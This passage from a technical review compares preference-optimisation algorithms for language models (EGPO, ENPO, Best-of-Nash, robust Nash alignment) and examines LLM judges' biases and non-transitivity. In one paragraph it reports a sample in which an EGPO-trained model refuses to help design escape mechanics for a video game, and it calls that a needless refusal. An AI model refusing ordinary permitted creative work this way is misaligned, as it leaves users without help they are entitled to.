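Some results in the table bound the KL divergence from the equilibrium and others bound the duality gap, so the table compares how fast these errors shrink rather than their size.

The symmetric cycle helps explain the difference between 1/ε² and 1/ε. To approximate the unregularised equilibrium to within ε, τ has to shrink in proportion to ε. An ordinary mirror-descent step then stays stable only if η shrinks with τ. Each step reduces the error by a fraction of about ητ, which is of order ε². With the look-ahead, η can stay fixed, so that fraction is of order ε.

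EGPO and ordinary mirror descent should behave similarly at larger τ, and they did in simulations with ten responses and random preferences. EGPO's lead was largest at τ = 0.01, and mirror descent nearly matched it at larger values. Nash-MD converged linearly, but to a policy with a positive duality gap, as expected when the opponent is a mixture that gives the reference policy a fixed weight (here 0.125).

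### EGPO on a small language model

The language-model test used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One copy, fine-tuned on example answers, served as the reference policy and the starting point for training. Another, fine-tuned on preference data, was the judge. The researchers trained each algorithm for ten passes over prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with τ = 0.1 and responses of at most 64 tokens. They compared the saved models on 100 test prompts, with ten responses to each. For each run, the table uses the saved model that had the highest win rate over the reference.

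| Algorithm | Win rate against the reference | EGPO's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | 73.6% |
| Online IPO, pairs from the current policy | 66.8% | 64.8% |
| Magnetic preference optimisation | 71.9% | 52.1% |
| Online IPO, near-uniform pairs | 72.8% | 57.2% |
| Nash-MD, near-uniform pairs | 72.9% | 54.2% |
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |

Online IPO with near-uniform pairs is the ordinary mirror-descent step without the look-ahead. Changing how the pairs are drawn raised online IPO's win rate by six points, and adding the look-ahead raised it by another 4.6. Both changes seem to matter, although differences of a few points are uncertain with only 100 prompts. EGPO's lead over magnetic preference optimisation in direct comparison is particularly small.

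The same 2-billion-parameter judge labelled the training pairs, selected the saved models and scored the results. The 77.4% therefore shows that EGPO optimised this judge's preferences well, but people might rank the models differently. In one published sample, a user asks how to design realistic escape methods for a video game about robbing a convenience store. The EGPO model replies that such a game would be a crime and suggests a puzzle game instead. The researchers count the model's warnings and safe alternatives in its favour, but many users would consider this reply a needless refusal.

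*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* also describes the judge's preferences as non-transitive, because magnetic preference optimisation beat Nash-MD directly but had a lower win rate against the reference. Both models beat the reference, however, so these results violate only the stricter condition of strong transitivity and do not form a cycle.

### Responses that the policy never tries

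The rates above assume that the algorithm knows, or can at least estimate, the judge's preferences on every response. A real algorithm learns only about the responses it samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li et al., 2026) proves that INPO can fail for this reason. At strength τ, the equilibrium can make a response up to e^(1/τ) times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the equilibrium may depend on a response that the reference policy almost never produces.

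The paper constructs a worst case in which INPO's duality gap stays above a fixed constant until it has sampled on the order of e^(1/(4τ)) pairs. At τ = 0.01, the gap would have at least a 90% chance of still being above that constant after 1.8 billion pairs. The paper's experiments used τ of 0.0025 or lower, at which the worst case would require far more pairs than anyone could sample, yet INPO still greatly improved the model.

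The proposed remedy, exploratory Nash preference optimisation (ENPO), adds a term that raises the likelihood of the current policy's own recent responses, which keeps the next policy close to the current one. It also adds another policy, the explorer, to help generate the pairs. The algorithm chooses the explorer to produce responses on which the current policy and some plausible alternative disagree most, relative to how tightly the existing data constrain that disagreement.

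Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO's total regret over T rounds, a measure related to the duality gap, grows roughly with √T and has no factor exponential in 1/τ. The proof assumes a finite set of policies that contains nearly every mirror-descent step. It also requires the number of judge calls per round to grow with the cube of the round number, reaching about a million in round 100. A second version reduces the total duality gap to order log T, but it must learn an explicit preference model and solve a game in every round.

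For language models they use DENPO, a less compute-intensive approximation that replaces the search for an explorer with a simple surrogate. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three training runs, with standard deviations in brackets, in percentage points. The starting model scored 28.6%.

| Step size | INPO | DENPO |
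|---|---|---|
| Default | 45.8% (0.5) | 44.3% (0.8) |
| 2 times | 44.2% (1.8) | 45.5% (0.9) |
| 4 times | 39.6% (1.8) | 47.5% (2.1) |
| 8 times | 26.8% (1.6) | 47.9% (1.5) |

At the default step size, INPO did slightly better than DENPO. DENPO's best result was only about two points above INPO's best, but DENPO tolerated much larger steps. The term that keeps each policy close to the last one could explain this tolerance even if exploration contributed nothing. The methods also differed in how many responses they sampled and which pairs they kept, so the comparison does not isolate the explorer's effect. A reward model supplied the preferences during training, and its scores cannot form cycles, so this experiment did not test DENPO on cyclic preferences.

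### Finding the equilibrium at decoding time

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and solves a small game for each prompt. Its **Best-of-Nash** method samples n responses from the reference policy and uses a preference model to compare every pair, which takes 2,016 comparisons per prompt when n = 64. A linear program then finds the unregularised equilibrium over these responses, and the method samples one of them according to the equilibrium probabilities.

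A second method replaces the linear program with optimistic mirror descent and returns the average of all its iterates. It is called Nash Mirror Descent but is a different algorithm from Nash-MD. Each policy is a list of n probabilities, so averaging them is trivial and the usual objection to average-iterate guarantees does not apply.

The theory accounts for errors in the preference model. Let δ be the model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference policy, and let C be the largest coverage coefficient of any policy. If n is at least 4C · log(2/δ), the duality gap of Best-of-Nash under the true preferences is at most 3δC. The bound for the second method is 5δC. Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap below δC/(2√2) in the worst case, so both methods are within a constant factor of the best possible.

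C equals one divided by the probability of the reference policy's least likely response. With ten equally likely responses and δ = 0.01, C is 10, and Best-of-Nash needs 212 samples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.3. For a language model, C is so large that the bound exceeds 1, which makes it uninformative because the duality gap in the unregularised game is never larger than 1. The bound is more useful for comparison with scalar rewards, where the best achievable error grows only with the square root of the coverage coefficient, and only coverage of the policy one hopes to match is relevant. Poor coverage is therefore more damaging under general preferences.

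Hosseini and colleagues tested both methods with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. They used 100 prompts from each dataset and 64 samples per prompt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the chosen responses with reference answers from the datasets, and draws count as half a win in the table.

| Method | Reddit summaries | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
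| Unchanged model | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

On the summaries, both methods roughly matched a version of the model trained with DPO. The gains in this table do not show how much the equilibrium adds over a simpler method that would use the same comparisons to return the response with the highest average win rate. Decoding-time methods also cannot return a good response that the unchanged model never samples. Hosseini and colleagues note that fine-tuning remains necessary if good responses are too rare.

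## The judge that labels the pairs

Online IPO and its relatives approach an equilibrium of the judge's preferences. The theory assumes these are the true preference probabilities. Developers cannot observe those, so they use one of three substitutes: a small model trained on human comparisons, a large language model prompted to choose the better response, or a model that rates responses, with the ratings converted into comparisons.

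PairRM, the judge Wu and colleagues used for SPPO, is a small trained model. It takes the prompt and both responses as one sequence and outputs s(y, y'), the log-odds that the first response is better. Each response's score depends on the response it is compared with, so s(y₁, y₂) and s(y₂, y₃) need not add up to s(y₁, y₃), and the model can represent cyclic preferences.

The drawback is the cost of judging every pair, which doubles if the model sees each pair in both orders. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a model that processes each response only once. It gives each response a vector and computes the log-odds from the two vectors. In two dimensions the formula is

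s(y, y') = v₁(y) · v₂(y') − v₂(y) · v₁(y').

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the symmetry condition always holds. If v₂ is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a difference between two scores, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart give a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time. With enough dimensions, the model can represent any table of preferences.

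On the artificial cycles described earlier, this model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models got 50% to 63% right. No set of scores can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the best they could do. The advantage was less clear when the two kinds of model served as judges in training. After three rounds, policies trained with the general model had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.1 points, but lower length-adjusted ones, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. They also wrote longer responses.

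Preferences derived from a judge's ratings are transitive, so they cannot contain cycles. General-preference methods were designed to drop the assumption of transitivity. They may still work well with a rating judge, but that would not be evidence that they handle cyclic preferences.

### Random errors shrink the margin

Suppose the judge reports the wrong verdict with probability ε, whichever responses it compares. The observed preference probability is then

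p̃ = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p),

and subtracting ½ gives

p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε) · (p − ½).

If the judge's error rate is ε, IPO's average target for the pair, (p − ½)/τ, shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε. Differences between win rates shrink by the same factor, so training on the noisy labels gives exactly the policy a perfect judge would give at strength τ/(1 − 2ε). The same holds for the regularised equilibrium. A nominal τ of 0.1 acts like 0.125 when 10% of verdicts are wrong and like 0.25 when 30% are wrong. A developer who knows the error rate can undo the effect by multiplying τ by 1 − 2ε.

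The correction does not recover the lost information, so reaching a given accuracy on closely matched responses takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many verdicts. This factor is about 1.6 at ε = 0.1 and more than six at ε = 0.3.

DPO's optimal margin shrinks more for stronger preferences. At ε = 0.1, it falls by a quarter for an 80% preference and by more than half for a 99% preference.

Real judges make more errors on close pairs, where a given error rate does less harm. An error rate of ε moves a pair's average target by 2ε · |p − ½|/τ, where p is the true preference. A 20% error rate therefore shifts the target by 0.02/τ when the true preference is 55% and by 0.18/τ when it is 95%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) makes a similar argument for rankings based on Bradley–Terry scores. It compares six judges' rankings of school texts and student essays with human ratings. For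 texts far apart in quality, judges that more often gave the same verdict in both presentation orders also ranked the texts more accurately, with a correlation of 0.90. For texts close in quality, the correlation was 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with only 12 data points.

### Showing each pair in both orders

A language model processes its input in sequence, so its verdict can depend on which response comes first. Let q(y, y') be the probability that the judge prefers y when y comes first. The symmetry condition fails whenever q(y, y') + q(y', y) differs from 1. Asking in both orders and averaging restores it:

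p(y ≻ y') = ½ · [q(y, y') + 1 − q(y', y)].

If the judge prefers y 90% of the time when y comes first and 60% when it comes second, averaging the two probabilities gives 75%. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) instead average PairRM's log-odds, which would give 79% here. The two methods always favour the same response. Ahmed and colleagues also rescale the log-odds to fit human comparisons, which is useful for IPO because its targets depend on the size of each preference.

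Random ordering has the same average effect with half the judge calls. Consider a judge that ignores the content and picks the first response with probability b, and otherwise follows p. Over both orders, its preferences satisfy

p̃ − ½ = (1 − b) · (p − ½),

so this position bias acts like random errors at a rate of b/2. It does more damage when the order depends on where the responses came from. If one model's responses always come second, they win only (1 − b) · p of their comparisons.

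The bias can change direction between tasks, so a fixed correction would not solve the problem. Brocai and Becker found that when GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts in the two orders disagreed, it had chosen the first text 97% of the time for the school texts and 3% of the time for the essays. The small model Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs of school texts, and otherwise always picked the first text. Its ranking still matched the human ranking nearly as closely as GPT-5.4 nano's did, although nano was consistent on 78% of pairs.

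### Biases that move the equilibrium

Averaging over orders does not remove a preference for a property of the response itself, such as its length or its resemblance to the judge's own writing. Suppose the judge adds a bonus b(y) to each response, so that

p̃(y ≻ y') = p(y ≻ y') + b(y) − b(y').

Each response's win rate then rises by its bonus minus a constant, which multiplies the reference policy by exp(b(y)/τ) in the equilibrium condition. The biased judge therefore leads to the same equilibrium as an unbiased judge would with a reference policy already tilted towards the responses the biased judge favours. A five-point bonus multiplies a response's reference odds by 1.65 at τ = 0.1 and by 148 at τ = 0.01. Collecting more labels from this judge reduces sampling error but does not remove the bias.

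Without regularisation, a bias can even help a response that the judge does not favour. In the earlier example, a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 60% and c beats a 60%. If the judge gives b a five-point bonus, a beats b only 85% of the time and b beats c 65%. At equilibrium, b's probability stays at 1/6, but a's rises from 1/6 to 1/4, because a still beats b, while the probability of c, which beats a, has fallen.

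### How often judges contradict themselves

Several groups have counted how often a judge's verdicts on three texts violate transitivity. A judge answering at random would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

| Study | Judge | Texts compared | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Answers from three models | 4–8% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answers from three models | 21–23% |
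| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, including GPT-4o mini | Summaries, judged for coherence | 0.8–4.1% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | PairRM, orders averaged | Summaries from trained policies | 1.4% |
| Brocai and Becker | Six small models, both orders | School texts and essays | 0.0% |

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) counts all violations of transitivity, while the other figures cover only strict cycles. GPT-4 Turbo's violation rate was highest when the three models being compared were similar in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo was close to random whichever models it compared. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, no cycles among the models remained.

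Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had LLM judges compare eight systems' summaries of each of 30 news articles. Few triples of summaries were cyclic, but 33% to 50% of the articles had at least one cycle for coherence, and up to 67% did for fluency. Even a low rate of cycles can affect many articles, because eight summaries form 56 triples. If cycles occurred independently in 0.8% of triples, 36% of articles would have at least one. The judge Mistral Small had a rate of 4.1%, which would have affected about 90% of articles if its cycles were independent. Only 50% had a cycle, so its contradictions were concentrated in fewer articles. Gupta and Kumar queried each pair three times, so they could not present the two summaries in each order equally often.

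Brocai and Becker counted a pair as a tie if the judge's verdict changed with the order of the responses, and then found no strict cycles. In most of the remaining violations of transitivity, A tied with B, and B with C, but A beat C. These results still fit the ranking A, B, C if the judge cannot detect small differences.

The PairRM figure is the most relevant to training, because the summaries came from policies trained with that judge. Ahmed and colleagues also measured how far PairRM's preferences were from the nearest Bradley–Terry model, and found an average distance of 0.38 in log-odds, or about three percentage points per comparison. As with human votes, the preferences often departed from Bradley–Terry but rarely formed cycles.

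Random errors do not explain every departure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. They tested for strong transitivity, which holds whenever choices come from one set of scores with identically distributed random errors. Every model violated it on every task by more than chance would allow, even with the prompt and the order fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

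Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers mix several consistent rankings, as a vote mixes the rankings of different people. A mixture often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture contained only one ranking, so it cannot explain the violations there. The tests also compare fixed lists of items rather than responses to a prompt.

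A judge that produces no cycles may still be unreliable. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (*Can LLMs Rank?*, 2026) point out that a judge that invented a new random ranking on every run would never produce a cycle within a run. They had models prioritise homeless households and emergency patients, and measured consistency both within and between runs. Of the three models tested, Llama had the fewest cycles and Qwen had the most stable rankings between runs.

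### A re-implementation of Direct Nash Optimization

In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently reimplemented the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, which trains with the DPO loss. In each of three rounds, the policy generated five responses per prompt. A teacher model, GPT-4o, supplied a sixth and rated all six from 0 to 6 in a single query. Responses rated 5 or higher became winners and were paired with responses rated at least two points lower, or at least one point lower if the policy's response had beaten the teacher's.

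The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. In the last column, Llama 3.1 70B or Mistral Large 2, rather than GPT-4o, rated the responses.

| Model | Before training | GPT-4o ratings | Open-weight ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 45.3% | 40.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 18.4% | 16.3% |

With open-weight judges, Llama kept 62% of the gain and Mistral kept 82%, so the ratings do not have to come from a proprietary model. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher's responses in those runs, so the finding applies only to the ratings.

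They then removed or changed parts of the procedure in a separate set of Llama runs.

| Version | Length-adjusted | Raw | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher always marked as winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

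Each change lowered the length-adjusted score by 6 to 9 points. The version without earlier pairs started from a different model, and it scored 9.9 points lower than a run that started from that same model. Most raw win rates hardly changed, so the apparent benefit of each part depends on the length adjustment, which nobody has validated for responses as long as those the full procedure produces.

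Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once. In another experiment, a run with the same two-point rating margin but separate scripts and a limit on training steps scored 37.7%. Implementation differences alone can therefore move the score about as much as some of the changes in the table.

GPT-4o was also the teacher, the evaluation judge and the opponent in these win rates. Tsai and colleagues cite a measure of how much a judge favours models trained on its own outputs. It averages about 24% when the judge and the data source are the same model, and 3% to 9% when they belong to the same family. Part of the gain may therefore come from resemblance to GPT-4o. The overlap also makes the judges harder to compare, because GPT-4o may have given better ratings or may have favoured the policy trained on its own preferences. GPT-4o's responses always came last in the rating query, so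 any position bias affected all of them in the same direction.

Another warning sign is that Mistral's average response grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters, and the rating instructions did nothing to control length. The study shows that the recipe transfers to other models and judges, but it does not test cyclic preferences.

Using a different model for the final evaluation removes only part of the overlap. Wu and colleagues evaluated SPPO with GPT-4, but they used PairRM both to label their training pairs and to choose their hyperparameters. Xu and colleagues found that model rankings also depend on the fixed opponent, just as offline IPO's result depends on its sampler. When they compared every model with every other instead, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

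### Training against an uncertain judge

**Robust Nash alignment**, which Ahmed and colleagues proposed in October 2026, treats the judge's probabilities as estimates and adds an adversary that may change them within a budget ρ. The budget limits the KL divergence of the new yes-or-no probabilities from the old ones, summed over all pairs. Narrow majorities are the easiest to overturn, since reducing a 54% majority to an even split takes a divergence of 0.003, compared with 0.14 for a 75% majority and 0.51 for a 90% majority.

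The policy maximises its payoff in the regularised preference game against the worst combination of opponent and altered preferences. If the true preferences lie within the budget, its payoff against any opponent is at least this worst-case value. That value cannot exceed one half, because an opponent can copy the policy.

Finding the worst case exactly is computationally hard, so Ahmed and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a penalty on changes to the preferences and adjust the penalty's weight γ during training. This gives a four-player game, with the policy and γ on one side and the opponent and the altered preferences on the other. They prove that, after T steps, the average policy's guaranteed value is within order 1/√T + ργ_min of the best possible, where γ_min is the smallest weight allowed. The proof requires γ_min to be at least 1/(4τ). At τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, the second term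 is at least 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about a win rate, which cannot exceed 1. A stronger assumption about the best value of γ removes this term. The theorem covers only small, fixed sets of responses, and none of the experiments verifies it.

The first experiment used 60 artificial cycles, each with one narrow majority and two solid ones. Robust training with a budget of 0.2 improved the worst-case value in all 60 games, by an average of 0.031, compared with ordinary training, which takes the judge's preferences as correct. When the preferences could change by only 0.05, the same robust policy did worse than the ordinary one, so setting the budget too high can reduce performance.

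A second test used three simulated groups of readers to judge continuations of film reviews, and varied the weight of each group. At τ = 0.01, the judge preferred the robust policy in 77% to 99% of cases, depending on the training budget and the size of the variation. These figures count exact ties as wins. They are highest for the smallest variations, which suggests that the robust policy usually won or tied under the original preferences too. Under those preferences, an exact regularised equilibrium can lose only to a policy that has moved further from the reference, so the figures may not measure robustness alone.

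For the language-model test, Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to summarise Reddit posts with PairRM as the judge. Three larger models not used in training compared its summaries with those of a Nash-MD-PG model. The robust version won 58% to 73% of comparisons in five of six combinations of judge and budget, and 49% in the sixth. These results are better evidence than a win rate from the training judge. However, the robust method also replaces Nash-MD-PG's mixed opponent with a separately trained one, which could account for part of the gain.
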